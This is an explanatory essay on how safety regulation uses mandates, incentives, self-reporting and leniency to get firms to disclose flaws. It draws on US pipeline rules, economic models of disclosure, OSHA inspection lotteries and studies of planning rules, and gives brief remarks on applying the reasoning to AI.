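# Incentives and mandates in safety regulation: how to get vulnerabilities and limitations disclosed

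## What are the main ways to regulate safety, and where does disclosure fit?

Safety regulation is the set of binding rules that governments use to limit the harm that products, workplaces and industrial plants do to people and the environment. It covers pipelines, aircraft and factories, and legislators have begun to extend it to AI models. Some rules specify exactly what a firm must install, some set a result and leave the method open, and others make the firm pay only after an accident. Governments and companies also use other tools to require or reward the disclosure of flaws that would otherwise stay hidden.

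Information matters here because a firm usually knows more about its product's flaws than the regulator does. The US, for example, has about 2.9 million miles of pipeline for gas, oil and refined fuel. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates their safety, had about 270 people working on pipelines in 2016, roughly half of them inspectors, according to the National Academies' *Applications of the Conceptual Framework* (2018). State agencies do about 80 per cent of the inspecting, but even so, no inspector can know each line as well as its operator does. Some gas systems still contain iron pipe from the early 1900s. Some older transmission lines have a shape that in-line inspection devices cannot pass through, and a single line may cross several kinds of soil and both farmland and towns.

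The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* calls this the firm's "special information advantage". The advantage includes both what a firm already knows and what it could find out. An operator that never inspects a stretch of pipe can't report any corrosion there, and whether inspecting is financially worthwhile for a firm is a separate question.

A flaw is either a vulnerability or an undisclosed limitation. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could exploit. A limitation is a condition under which a product fails or becomes unreliable, with or without an attacker, such as the pressure above which a corroded pipe will burst.

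### Four types of rule

PHMSA asked the National Academies to compare ways of writing safety rules, especially rules meant to prevent rare catastrophes. The committee published its report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, in 2018. The report's central tool is a grid based on two distinctions, which the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sets out.

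Rules differ in whether they target means or ends. A means-based rule requires a firm to take or avoid an action, and an ends-based rule requires it to reach or avoid a result. Rules also differ in how much of the problem they address. A "micro" rule deals with one contributor to the risk, and a "macro" rule deals with the risk as a whole. The US road safety agency writes both micro and macro rules. It has issued hundreds of standards for lights, brakes, stability and so on, each addressing one cause of crashes or injuries. For fuel economy, it sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the manufacturer decide on weight, engine size and aerodynamics.

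| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **One component (micro)** | Micro-means: install a particular type of valve | Micro-ends: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| **The whole risk (macro)** | Macro-means: set up and run a safety management programme | Macro-ends: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

Most of these categories have plainer names. A procedural mandate requires specified actions or management steps, whatever result they produce, so the term covers the whole "means" column. A management-based rule is a macro procedural mandate that requires a firm to analyse its own risks and to write and follow its own plan. A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the firm choose how to reach it. Liability, the most familiar macro-ends rule, is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened.

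The types differ in how much the regulator has to know. To require a particular valve, officials must understand the hazard, the remedy and the firms' operations well enough to be confident that the valve suits nearly all the firms. Under a performance standard, officials do not have to choose the remedy, but they need a result they can measure and good reason to think it is related to the harm they care about. Otherwise they may regulate whatever is easiest to measure, which the National Academies call the "streetlight effect".

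Under a management-based rule, the people who know the plant do the analysis, and the regulator judges whether it is sound. Judging it is difficult. PHMSA's inspectors were used to checklists, and the agency has had trouble hiring people who can audit a plan, partly because industry pays better. The evidence on whether such plans reduce harm is uneven. Liability requires the least knowledge in advance, since an explosion is hard to hide, but someone must still put a price on the damage and often prove fault.

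### Why "prescriptive" and "performance-based" mislead

Regulators and industry mostly describe rules as "prescriptive", usually as a criticism, or "performance-based", usually as praise. The committee thought these labels confused the choice more than they clarified it.

The main problem is that people use "performance-based" in two incompatible ways. Some mean a performance standard. Others mean a management-based rule, which does not require any particular level of performance, so a firm could write its plan, follow it, suffer a disaster and still have complied. Such a rule is prescriptive in the ordinary sense, because it prescribes how managers must manage. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* suggests that people confuse the two kinds of rule because both give firms some flexibility.

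Even that flexibility depends on what technology is available. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one of its tailpipe emission limits by nearly 90 per cent. The limit was a performance standard, so engine makers could meet it however they liked, but only catalytic converters could do the job at the time. Most manufacturers therefore had about as much choice as if the agency had ordered them to fit one.

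Federal agencies have a reason to call their rules performance-based, whatever the rules require. A presidential order still in force when the committee reported directs agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible, and White House guidance is generally to prefer performance standards to design standards. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who sat on the committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, made a related complaint in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017). They wrote that regulators had relied for years on ambiguous labels and generic lists of pros and cons, when what matters is how well a rule fits the problem and the people who must enforce it. A regulator can use the grid to describe the options but not to rank them, and the committee conceded that systematic research comparing the types under different conditions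 hardly exists.

### One hazard, four rules

Pipeline failure is a good test of the grid because US law applies all four types of regulation to it. The National Academies counted an average of 280 serious failures a year in the US between 2006 and 2015, including 33 a year that killed or hospitalized people. Most reported failures were slow leaks, but ruptures can be far worse. In 2010 a gas transmission line in San Bruno, California, burst and exploded, killing 8 people and damaging more than 100 homes.

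**Corrosion protection (micro-means).** Buried steel corrodes from the outside. Engineers' trusted remedy is cathodic protection, which generally means applying a low-voltage electric current to the pipe, and it works under a wide range of conditions. Because the cause is well understood and one remedy suits almost everyone, PHMSA orders operators to install it. Real rules seldom fit a single category, though. *External corrosion control*, in the eCFR (the government's online code of federal regulations), also requires each system to deliver a level of protection that meets stated criteria, so the procedural mandate contains a small performance standard.

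**A pressure limit (micro-ends).** Too much internal pressure can also crack a pipe or split its seam. The pressure a pipe can bear depends on the type of steel, wall thickness and fabrication method, and many combinations are safe. PHMSA therefore provides a formula for the maximum safe operating pressure and leaves the combination to the designer, who may have other aims, such as moving more gas through the line.

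**A damage-prevention plan (macro-means).** Excavators and ploughs hit pipelines, often with people nearby. A "call before you dig" system, which lets anyone planning to excavate give notice first, works everywhere, and PHMSA's requirement that operators use one is micro-means. The remaining risk varies with the route, so each operator must also write its own damage-prevention programme, which is the macro-means part. Depending on what lies above the pipe, the operator might send out patrols, fit protective casing or expand its public awareness campaigns.

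Since 2000, PHMSA has applied the same reasoning more broadly through "integrity management" rules, which require operators to assess and control the threats to their lines as a whole. The agency had found that many past accidents had several causes at once, such as earlier damage combined with a control failure and an operator's mistake, and a rule about one component would not address that combination.

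**Liability for a rupture (macro-ends).** Federal pipeline law contains no general duty to operate safely, so this type of rule comes from other laws. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the responsible party pays for damage from a spill, but not for personal injury. Tort law, which governs civil claims for harm, covers much of the rest. Victims sued after a corroded gas main ruptured in Allentown, Pennsylvania, in 2011 and killed five people. The State of Michigan sued after more than 800,000 gallons of crude oil escaped into a tributary of the Kalamazoo River. Operators who could face such claims have reason to take precautions that no official has thought to order, though less so if managers expect insurance or bankruptcy to absorb the loss.

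Liability gives firms a reason to prevent harm, but it can also discourage them from disclosing what might cause it. Fear of liability has reportedly stopped operators from sharing safety data with one another and with regulators, which has made it harder for PHMSA to judge whether its rules work. In 2016 Congress required the creation of a working group to find ways to encourage operators to share inspection results.

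### What a rule demands, and why a firm complies

The grid sorts rules by what they command but does not cover why anyone would obey them. Coglianese's earlier *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) separates the two, dividing every regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. The command may concern means, ends, planning or information. The consequences may be penalties, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, or benefits, such as a product approval or an exemption from another rule. They may be all-or-nothing or increase gradually, as an emissions tax does with each extra unit of pollution.

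A mandate sets what a firm must do, and an incentive gives it a reason to comply. That reason can be a penalty, a payment, the firm's reputation or protection from legal action, so a fine is as much an incentive as a bounty. In principle, any of these can motivate compliance with almost any mandate. A regulator can therefore use mandates and incentives together, although people often treat them as alternatives because they merge the question of what a firm must do with the question of why it would comply.

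Disclosure shows why the separation is useful, because its place in the grid depends on its purpose. The National Academies class a duty to publish as micro-means if the regulator wants consumers to know something, and as macro-means if the regulator wants the firm to notice its own contribution to a problem and deal with it.

Disclosure can be mandatory. Under the eCFR's *Reporting safety-related conditions*, US pipeline operators must, without payment, tell the government about certain dangerous conditions before they cause accidents. These include corrosion that has left the wall of a higher-stress pipe too thin for its permitted pressure, physical damage that impairs such a pipe, and pressure beyond the allowed margin.

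Yet the same rule also rewards fast repair. For many of the listed conditions, an operator that completes a proper repair before the filing deadline need not report at all. The regulator then never hears of a defect that other operators with similar pipe might have wanted to know about. Even after a repair, an operator must still report excess pressure on a transmission line or general corrosion that has thinned the pipe wall too far.

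Pipeline penalties show the reverse case, a mandate that carries rewards. The maximum is $272,926 per violation per day and $2,729,245 for a related series of violations, under the eCFR. Within those limits, the U.S. Code directs the government to consider whether the violator disclosed and corrected the problem before the regulator discovered it. PHMSA's *Civil Penalty Summary* (2025) attaches approximate sums:

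| Factor | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|
| Nature of the violation | adds $1,862 to $9,310 |
| Regulator or public brought it to light | adds up to $14,896 |
| Operator reported it first | "variable credit" |
| Operator found it, addressed the cause and corrected it before PHMSA knew | subtracts $27,930 |
| Operator tried to conceal it | raises the culpability charge to the maximum |

The highest charges for the nature of the violation and for its discovery by someone else, plus the lowest charge for its gravity ($1,862), total $26,068. The credit for early correction is larger than that, so on these rough figures an operator with a clean record could pay nothing for a minor violation that it had already put right. However, an operator can earn this fixed credit for correcting the violation without having reported anything. Reporting earns only the credit whose size is not stated.

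Penalties for serious failures are much larger. In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that PHMSA had proposed a $9.6 million penalty, the largest it had ever proposed in a pipeline safety case (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Record Fine Against Pipeline Operator*, 2026). The penalty followed an underwater failure in 2023 that released 1.1 million gallons of crude oil into the Gulf (S&P Global, 2026).

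### Tools that reward disclosure

A disclosure incentive is a payment, reduced penalty or legal protection that someone receives for revealing a flaw. One example is PHMSA's credit for operators who self-report. Self-reporting means telling a regulator about one's own violation, error or flaw before the regulator finds it. It directly addresses the firm's information advantage over the regulator because it draws on what the firm already knows, but it depends on the firm having looked for problems.

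Other tools let outsiders report flaws, and these are most developed in software. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a published channel, with rules, through which anyone can report a flaw to the organisation responsible. A bug bounty adds a standing offer to pay for valid reports. In both cases, someone has to triage the reports, deciding which are valid and how serious they are.

Coordinated disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, governs when the finder of a flaw makes it public. The finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed deadline, so the firm has time to repair the product but cannot rely on the finder to stay silent indefinitely.

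A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people or firms from legal action if they meet stated conditions. It can cover a company that reports its own violation, or an outside researcher who could otherwise be sued for the testing that uncovered a flaw.

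## When does it pay a firm to look for flaws and report them?

Publishing a flaw can reduce a firm's sales, and reporting it to a regulator can bring a fine, so a firm needs a reason to do either. Economists have modelled both choices. In the early models, the firm already knew about the flaw. Later models added the firm's decision whether to look for flaws at all, which changed several of the earlier conclusions.

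### Why silence can count against a seller

The most optimistic argument, which economists call unravelling, is that firms will disclose even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. He therefore does best to state the true number.

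The same reasoning applies to safety. The firm with the safest product publishes its test results to stand out, which lowers the average safety of the firms that remain silent. The next safest firm then has a reason to publish, and so on, until only the worst firm is silent and customers can infer that its product is the least safe. Grossman showed that this works even for a single seller who will never meet the customer again, when the temptation to mislead is greatest. If he is right, a law against lying makes a duty to disclose unnecessary.

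Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman reveals everything relevant. Milgrom noted that the buyer must be able to verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman can then report the most favourable results, up to the buyer's limit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

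Disclosure must also be easy to make and easy to check. Grossman noted that a doctor might have to teach a patient four years of medical school before the patient could appreciate his work on ulcers. When quality is hard to demonstrate but failure is easy to see, a warranty can signal quality instead. In Grossman's model, a seller who offers less than a full warranty reveals that the product is worse than he would like buyers to think.

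### Buyers who cannot tell whether a firm has tested

Unravelling also requires that the seller know the product's quality and that buyers be sure the seller knows it. Firms often have to pay to find out. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can buy information about the harm their products cause. The cost of this information varies from firm to firm, and buyers cannot observe it, so they cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding a risk or never looked for one.

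If a firm with bad test results stays silent, buyers can't tell it from a firm that hasn't tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product's expected harm is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and that half of all firms have tested their products. In equilibrium, buyers assume that a silent firm's product will do about $59 of harm. Tested firms publish figures lower than this and withhold higher ones. The buyers' assumption is correct on average, because the silent group mixes untested firms, which average $50, with firms that are hiding bad results, which average about $79.

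Unravelling therefore stops partway. If 90 per cent of firms have tested, the cut-off rises only to about $76, so firms with the worst quarter of tested products can still stay silent and be mistaken for the untested 10 per cent. The cut-off reaches $100 only when every firm has tested and buyers know it. Untested firms are worse off, since buyers think their products are more dangerous than the average untested product really is. These firms would like to prove that they don't know their products' risks, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this.

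### How compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

Requiring firms to publish whatever they learn is better for buyers, given what firms already know, but it also gives firms less reason to test.

In the example, if disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests and finds $80 of harm can stay silent, and buyers will treat its product as a $59 risk. If disclosure is compulsory, the firm has to sell the product as an $80 risk. Buyers then infer that a silent firm has not tested, so they treat its product as a $50 risk. Compulsory disclosure leaves firms worse off when they find serious harm and better off when they don't test, so fewer of them test.

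Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to test too little under compulsory disclosure, because they cannot capture all the benefit that buyers get from better information. When the demand curve is a straight line, the firm's gain from testing is exactly half of society's. Letting firms hide bad results acts as a crude subsidy for testing. Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple way to describe when each is better.

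This result is a weaker argument against mandates than it may seem. Voluntary disclosure does better only because more firms test and some of them publish good results, but the bad results stay hidden. Firms in the model also cannot fix the flaws they find, so information affects who buys a product but not how dangerous it is. The model shows that mandatory disclosure can reduce testing, but not that it makes products less safe.

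A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure, if it knew which tests to require. Existing testing rules are narrow. US bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke.

Liability can also change the result, depending on its form. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they don't need to know the risk, and compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to know the risk to estimate its liability and set its price. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Buyers therefore bear any harm from a careful firm's product, and the conflict between testing and disclosure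 returns.

### Reporting to a regulator

Regulators can punish silence more directly than buyers can. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out what penalty would get violators to report themselves without encouraging the offence. A violator that stays silent expects to pay the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so it reports if the penalty for self-reporting is no more than that. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty for self-reporting can be at most $100,000, a 90 per cent discount.

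If the regulator sets r at qF or slightly below, deterrence hardly changes, because someone considering a violation expects to pay about the same as before. The regulator saves money because it does not have to investigate those who confess, and violators who dislike risk can pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine. The discount should shrink as evidence accumulates, so that someone who confesses just after a crime, when the police know little, gets a larger reduction than someone who confesses when the police are close to solving it.

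The savings from self-reporting depend on how the regulator finds violations. Traffic police posted at the roadside cost about the same whether or not some drivers confess to illegal turns. Handling reports also costs money, and that cost can exceed the savings if investigations are cheap or rare.

Kaplow and Shavell suggested several reasons why many violators still stay silent. Penalty discounts for reporting are often modest even when detection is far from certain. Some violators underestimate their chance of being caught, and others know theirs is unusually low. Some don't know they have broken a rule. For example, a firm may be unaware that a chemical it uses counts as toxic. A lower penalty won't lead that firm to report unless it first has a reason to look for violations.

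### When looking makes a fine more likely

When rules are numerous and technical, a firm can easily be unaware that it is breaking them. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) cites Occidental Petroleum's estimate that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaking emissions at four Texas facilities. The paper models a firm that must pay for an audit before it can fix any problems. Its central assumption is that the audit itself makes a fine more likely, because it creates documents that investigators can find and information that employees can leak.

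In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) give the example of the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado. A costly internal review found that beer spilled during production was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the findings, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, it would never have known about otherwise. They also recount that firms demanded protection from such penalties, and that several states responded by keeping audit documents out of court. By 2000, 21 states had some form of this "audit privilege".

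An ordinary fine discourages audits for two reasons. First, some of the problems an audit uncovers would cost more to fix than the harm they do. The firm will leave those unfixed, so the audit only makes a fine more likely. Second, when a problem is worth fixing, the audit saves the firm only the fine it would have expected to pay without an audit, when the chance of detection was low. If the regulator has set the fine so that the expected fine equals the harm at the higher, post-audit chance of detection, the firm saves less than the harm it prevents.

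Pfaff and Sanchirico would therefore impose larger fines on firms that have not looked for flaws, so that the expected fine equals the harm whether or not a firm looks. Regulators can rarely observe how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed several indirect signs of that effort.

One sign of whether a firm has audited itself is how the regulator found the violation. Suppose the regulator catches 30 per cent of violators that have audited and 15 per cent of those that have not, and finds incriminating documents in 70 per cent of the cases against the first group and 20 per cent of those against the second. If the fine is one and a third times the harm where there are documents and eight times the harm where there are none, the expected fine equals the harm for both groups. (The article gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with one and a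 third.) Incriminating documents would normally count against a firm, but here they lower its fine because they suggest that it audited.

Another proposal adds a penalty for any flaw that the firm didn't know about but would have fixed if it had known. Criminal law usually does the opposite and punishes knowledge.

The proposal closest to existing policy is to lower fines for firms that disclose violations. This gives firms a reason to look for violations, since they can disclose only what they have looked for. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy reduces fines this way, though it also requires the firm to fix the problem. But firms choose what to report, so a firm might disclose minor violations in the hope that inspectors will then leave it alone and miss the serious ones.

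### A worked example

A made-up case shows how much stronger an incentive a firm needs to search for flaws than to report them. The fine F, which covers everything the firm pays if the regulator catches it, is $1,000,000, and the chance of detection q is 0.1. The product has a 0.3 chance of having a flaw that breaks the rules. An audit costs $20,000 and always finds such a flaw, and repair costs another $20,000.

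The fine applies even if the firm did not know of the flaw. A secret repair doesn't protect the firm either, because the regulator can still discover and punish the earlier violation. If it did, a firm could spend $20,000 on a secret repair and would have no reason to report anything.

If a firm already knows about the flaw, staying silent costs it an average of $100,000 (0.1 × $1,000,000). Reporting costs it r plus the $20,000 repair, so it reports if r is below $80,000.

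A firm that does not know whether it has a flaw expects to pay $30,000 (0.3 × $100,000) if it does nothing. If it audits and reports what it finds, it expects to pay $20,000 + 0.3 × (r + $20,000). This is $30,000 or less only if r is at most about $13,300.

| Chance of detection (q) | Highest r at which a firm reports a flaw it knows about | Highest r at which a firm audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $80,000 | about $13,300 |
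| 0.2 | $180,000 | about $113,300 |

In both rows, the two limits are about $66,700 apart, which is the average cost of finding one flaw (the cost of the audit divided by the chance of a flaw). A regulator that wants firms to search has to forgive that much more of the penalty than one that only wants reports. It can keep a larger penalty only if detection becomes more likely. Doubling the chance of detection raises the limit for audits more than eightfold. Doubling the fine would do the same in theory, but a firm cannot pay more than it has.

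If the chance of detection falls below about 8.7 per cent, the firm will not audit even if the regulator waives the whole penalty. At 5 per cent, the regulator would have to pay the firm about $36,700 for each flaw to get it to audit, much like a bug bounty paid to outsiders.

Firms have even less incentive to search for rare flaws. If the chance of a flaw were 0.1 instead of 0.3, finding one would cost $200,000 on average, and a full waiver would not make the search worthwhile even with a 0.2 chance of detection. A regulator worried about rare but catastrophic flaws would probably have to order the search or pay for it.

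With no leniency, the audit would raise the firm's expected costs from $30,000 to $50,000. The firm would spend $20,000 on the audit, stay silent about any flaw and still expect $30,000 in fines. If the audit's paper trail doubled the chance of detection, as Pfaff and Sanchirico fear, the total would be $80,000.

In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short (2007) reviewed the few studies of self-reporting available at the time and concluded that firms mostly come forward when they fear getting caught.

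### What leniency costs

Kaplow and Shavell's discount preserves deterrence because the violator expects to pay the same whether or not it reports. In the worked example, a firm that reports would pay a penalty of about $80,000 plus the repair. A penalty of $13,300 makes the audit worthwhile but deters less. Suppose a firm could gain $50,000 by knowingly selling the flawed product. Without leniency, it expects to lose $100,000, so it doesn't sell. With leniency, it can sell the product, report itself, pay $33,300 for the penalty and repair, and keep $16,700.

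A regulator can limit this by taking back whatever the firm gained from the violation, as the Audit Policy does, and by reserving leniency for accidental flaws. But firms influence how often accidents happen. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) reviews earlier models by Robert Innes and Anthony Heyes in which a lower penalty for self-reporting can lead firms to take less care.

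Stafford's own model shows that leniency for accidental violations can increase deliberate ones, even when deliberate violations never qualify for leniency. The regulator sorts facilities into a good group, which it inspects rarely (a 5 per cent chance per period in her illustration), and a target group, which it inspects often (25 per cent). Each facility decides whether to pay to control its pollution, and failing to do so is a deliberate violation. A facility may also have an accidental spill, which it can discover only through an audit.

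A facility caught in any violation goes into the target group. It can return to the good group after a clean inspection or, if the regulator rewards self-reporting, after reporting a violation itself. In the illustration, a clean inspection returns it 20 per cent of the time, while reporting a spill returns it 80 per cent of the time and carries only a hundredth of the normal fine.

Some facilities then self-report instead of complying. A facility in the target group may stop controlling its pollution because reporting a spill is a cheaper way to leave the group. One in the good group may also stop, since it has less reason to avoid the target group.

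Other facilities respond in the opposite way. Reporting a spill helps a facility only if inspectors do not also catch the facility committing a deliberate violation, so some facilities that had neither audited nor controlled their pollution start to do both. Each response generally occurs only over a small range of costs. Stafford had no data on how many real facilities fall within those ranges, so the model cannot predict the overall effect on pollution.

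Every change in penalties or inspection rates that Stafford examined had some drawback. Lower penalties for reported spills increase audits and reports in the target group but can reduce pollution control. Higher fines for spills that inspectors find can increase audits in both groups, but reports may fall.

Fewer reports would not necessarily be a bad sign. In Stafford's model, unlike in the worked example, inspectors cannot detect a spill once a facility has cleaned it up, so the facility may audit, repair the damage and tell no one. She therefore warns against judging a self-reporting policy only by the number of disclosures it produces.

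## Do required safety procedures reduce harm?

Regulators seldom find out what a safety rule has achieved, because they usually impose it on every firm at once, leaving no firms without the rule for comparison. Workplace inspections are an exception because inspectors can't visit every factory. When they choose workplaces by lottery, researchers can compare those selected for inspection with similar ones that weren't.

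### Inspections by lottery

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar workplaces they had not picked. The inspected group's injury rate fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and the cost of its injuries fell by 26 per cent. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employers' jobs, sales, credit ratings or chances of survival. The estimates are imprecise because the sample was small. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, converted from the published logarithms, run from about 2 to 16 per cent for the injury rate and from about 8 to 40 per cent for the cost.

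The comparison group is the study's main weakness. The researchers did not have the list from which the names were drawn, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited, so the comparison group may include selected firms that they skipped. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate", although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

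The same three researchers later studied a true lottery in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), using records from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each year, OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. Workplaces on the main list averaged 12.8 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, counting only those that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer, compared with a private-sector average of 2.3.

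Inspectors arrived unannounced, walked through the site looking for hazards and discussed any violations with the managers. OSHA issued citations for violations a few weeks later, usually with a fine. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 on average, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research.

Arnold Ventures reports one of two sets of results, from the analysis specified in advance, which covers 13,251 workplaces in the lotteries of 2001 to 2010. Selection by the lottery reduced injuries involving days away from work by 3 per cent over the inspection year and the next three years. Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the selected workplaces, and for those the reduction was 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100, which just misses the usual threshold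 of 5. Arnold Ventures calls the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

The 2023 article reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the 4 per cent estimate does not correct for later inspections in the comparison group. Within four years of a lottery, OSHA had inspected 28 per cent of the workplaces not selected, as Johnson and colleagues show in their appendix, and those inspections made the two groups more alike. Together, the studies support a modest effect, probably between 4 and 9 per cent.

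The federal study also relies on injuries that employers reported to OSHA. An inspection might push an employer to keep fuller records, which would hide a real improvement, or lead the employer to report fewer injuries to keep inspectors away. Johnson and colleagues reduced this risk by concentrating on the most serious injuries, which employers misreport less. The Californian study used workers' compensation claims instead, so its similar result is somewhat reassuring.

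Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most injuries. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have worked nearly as well.

In both studies, the inspected and uninspected workplaces were subject to the same rules, so the results show what an inspection adds to existing rules. Neither study varied the type of rule, so neither shows whether requiring a particular machine guard prevents more injuries than limiting exposure or requiring a safety plan.

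### When a regulator should ask for a plan

The evidence on management-based rules is weaker, partly because of where regulators use them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out two conditions that favour these rules over the alternatives in the four-type grid: the regulator cannot cheaply measure the result it wants, and firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one set of instructions to suit them all.

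| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms vary or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is cheap to measure** | Specific instructions or a performance standard | Performance standard |
| **Result is costly to measure** | Specific instructions | Management-based rule |

The second condition can arise quickly, as it did with fruit juice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that even producers of comparable juices had different suppliers, techniques and buildings. OSHA's rule on hazardous chemicals covers more than 25,000 facilities, from refineries to public wastewater plants, and no official could list everything that might go wrong in each.

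The first condition makes the rule hard to evaluate later. If the regulator could measure the result cheaply, it would probably have set a performance standard instead.

A management-based rule also directly addresses firms' failure to look for their own flaws. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a manager may ignore an improvement that would benefit both the firm and the public, because the expected saving does not cover the cost of searching for it. A compulsory analysis forces the firm to pay that cost, after which it may make the profitable improvements without further pressure.

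But many improvements will cost the firm more than they save. Coglianese and Lazer therefore distinguish a duty to plan from a duty to carry out the plan. A duty to plan is enough only if the firm's interests largely coincide with the public's. Otherwise the regulator has to enforce both duties, because the firm will write a cheap plan if the regulator can judge only whether the plan is followed, and will write a good plan but not carry it out if the regulator can judge only the plan itself.

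Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, applied the same reasoning to AI. They argue that AI products vary so much and change so quickly that fixed rules will often miss the harm. For example, a ban on using race as a variable does not stop a model from discriminating through postcodes that correlate with race. They make an exception for narrow uses such as AI-assisted car brakes, which can reasonably be given the same performance test as other brakes.

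### Plans to reduce pollution

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act is one of the purest planning rules. It requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace them through the plant, write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it. Firms do not have to follow the plan, and the public cannot read it. The state credits the law with at least part of a 41 per cent fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. But Coglianese and Lazer note that emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable law.

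Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those covered by such laws with those that were not. Covered plants reduced the total weight of their toxic releases more than the others did, and they were more likely to cut pollution at its source. This is the best evidence that requiring firms to plan can change what they do, even when the law sets no target.

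How long the change lasts is less certain. The National Academies cite Bennear's study among research suggesting that the effect is hard to sustain, as planning becomes a paperwork exercise for at least some firms. They suggest that a new rule may draw managers' attention to problems they had ignored, but that staying diligent gets harder once the easy problems are fixed.

Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, measures the effect of a related group of state programmes. Most of these used free technical advice, training and grants to encourage firms to prevent pollution, without requiring them to, though many states also charged filing fees or penalised firms that failed to report. Bui followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003. After a state adopted a programme, the average plant's releases fell by about 12 per cent more than they otherwise would have.

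Nearly all of that fall came from states that acted before a federal pollution prevention law of 1990. The fall was about 24 per cent in those states, compared with about 5 per cent in states that acted later, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Bui suspects that plants in the later states had already learned the techniques from those in the early states. The benefit of training programmes in the early states was large at first but then shrank, and Bui suggests that firms may have relaxed when the stricter regulation they feared did not arrive.

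She also estimates that the federal law itself cut releases by 65 to 76 per cent, but that figure deserves less weight. The law applied to every plant from 1990, so there were no unaffected plants to compare, and the estimate could include the effects of other changes at about the same time.

Both studies rely on the emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register, and regulators could rarely check those figures. Bui's results suggest that this matters a good deal, because filing fees in the early states were associated with higher reported releases. A fee is unlikely to make a plant pollute more. Bui attributes the higher figures to more cautious reporting by plants under closer scrutiny, since regulators are less likely to punish overreporting than underreporting.

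Penalties for failing to report had little effect overall, but they lowered reported releases of chemicals that regulators could monitor more easily, including air pollutants regulated under the Clean Air Act. Such penalties work only if the regulator can detect a failure to report. For chemicals that are harder to monitor, a change in reported releases could reflect a change in pollution, in reporting or in both.

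### Food safety plans

For most of the twentieth century, US meat inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can detect bacteria, but they are too slow to guide production, and perishable meat may have to leave the plant before the results arrive.

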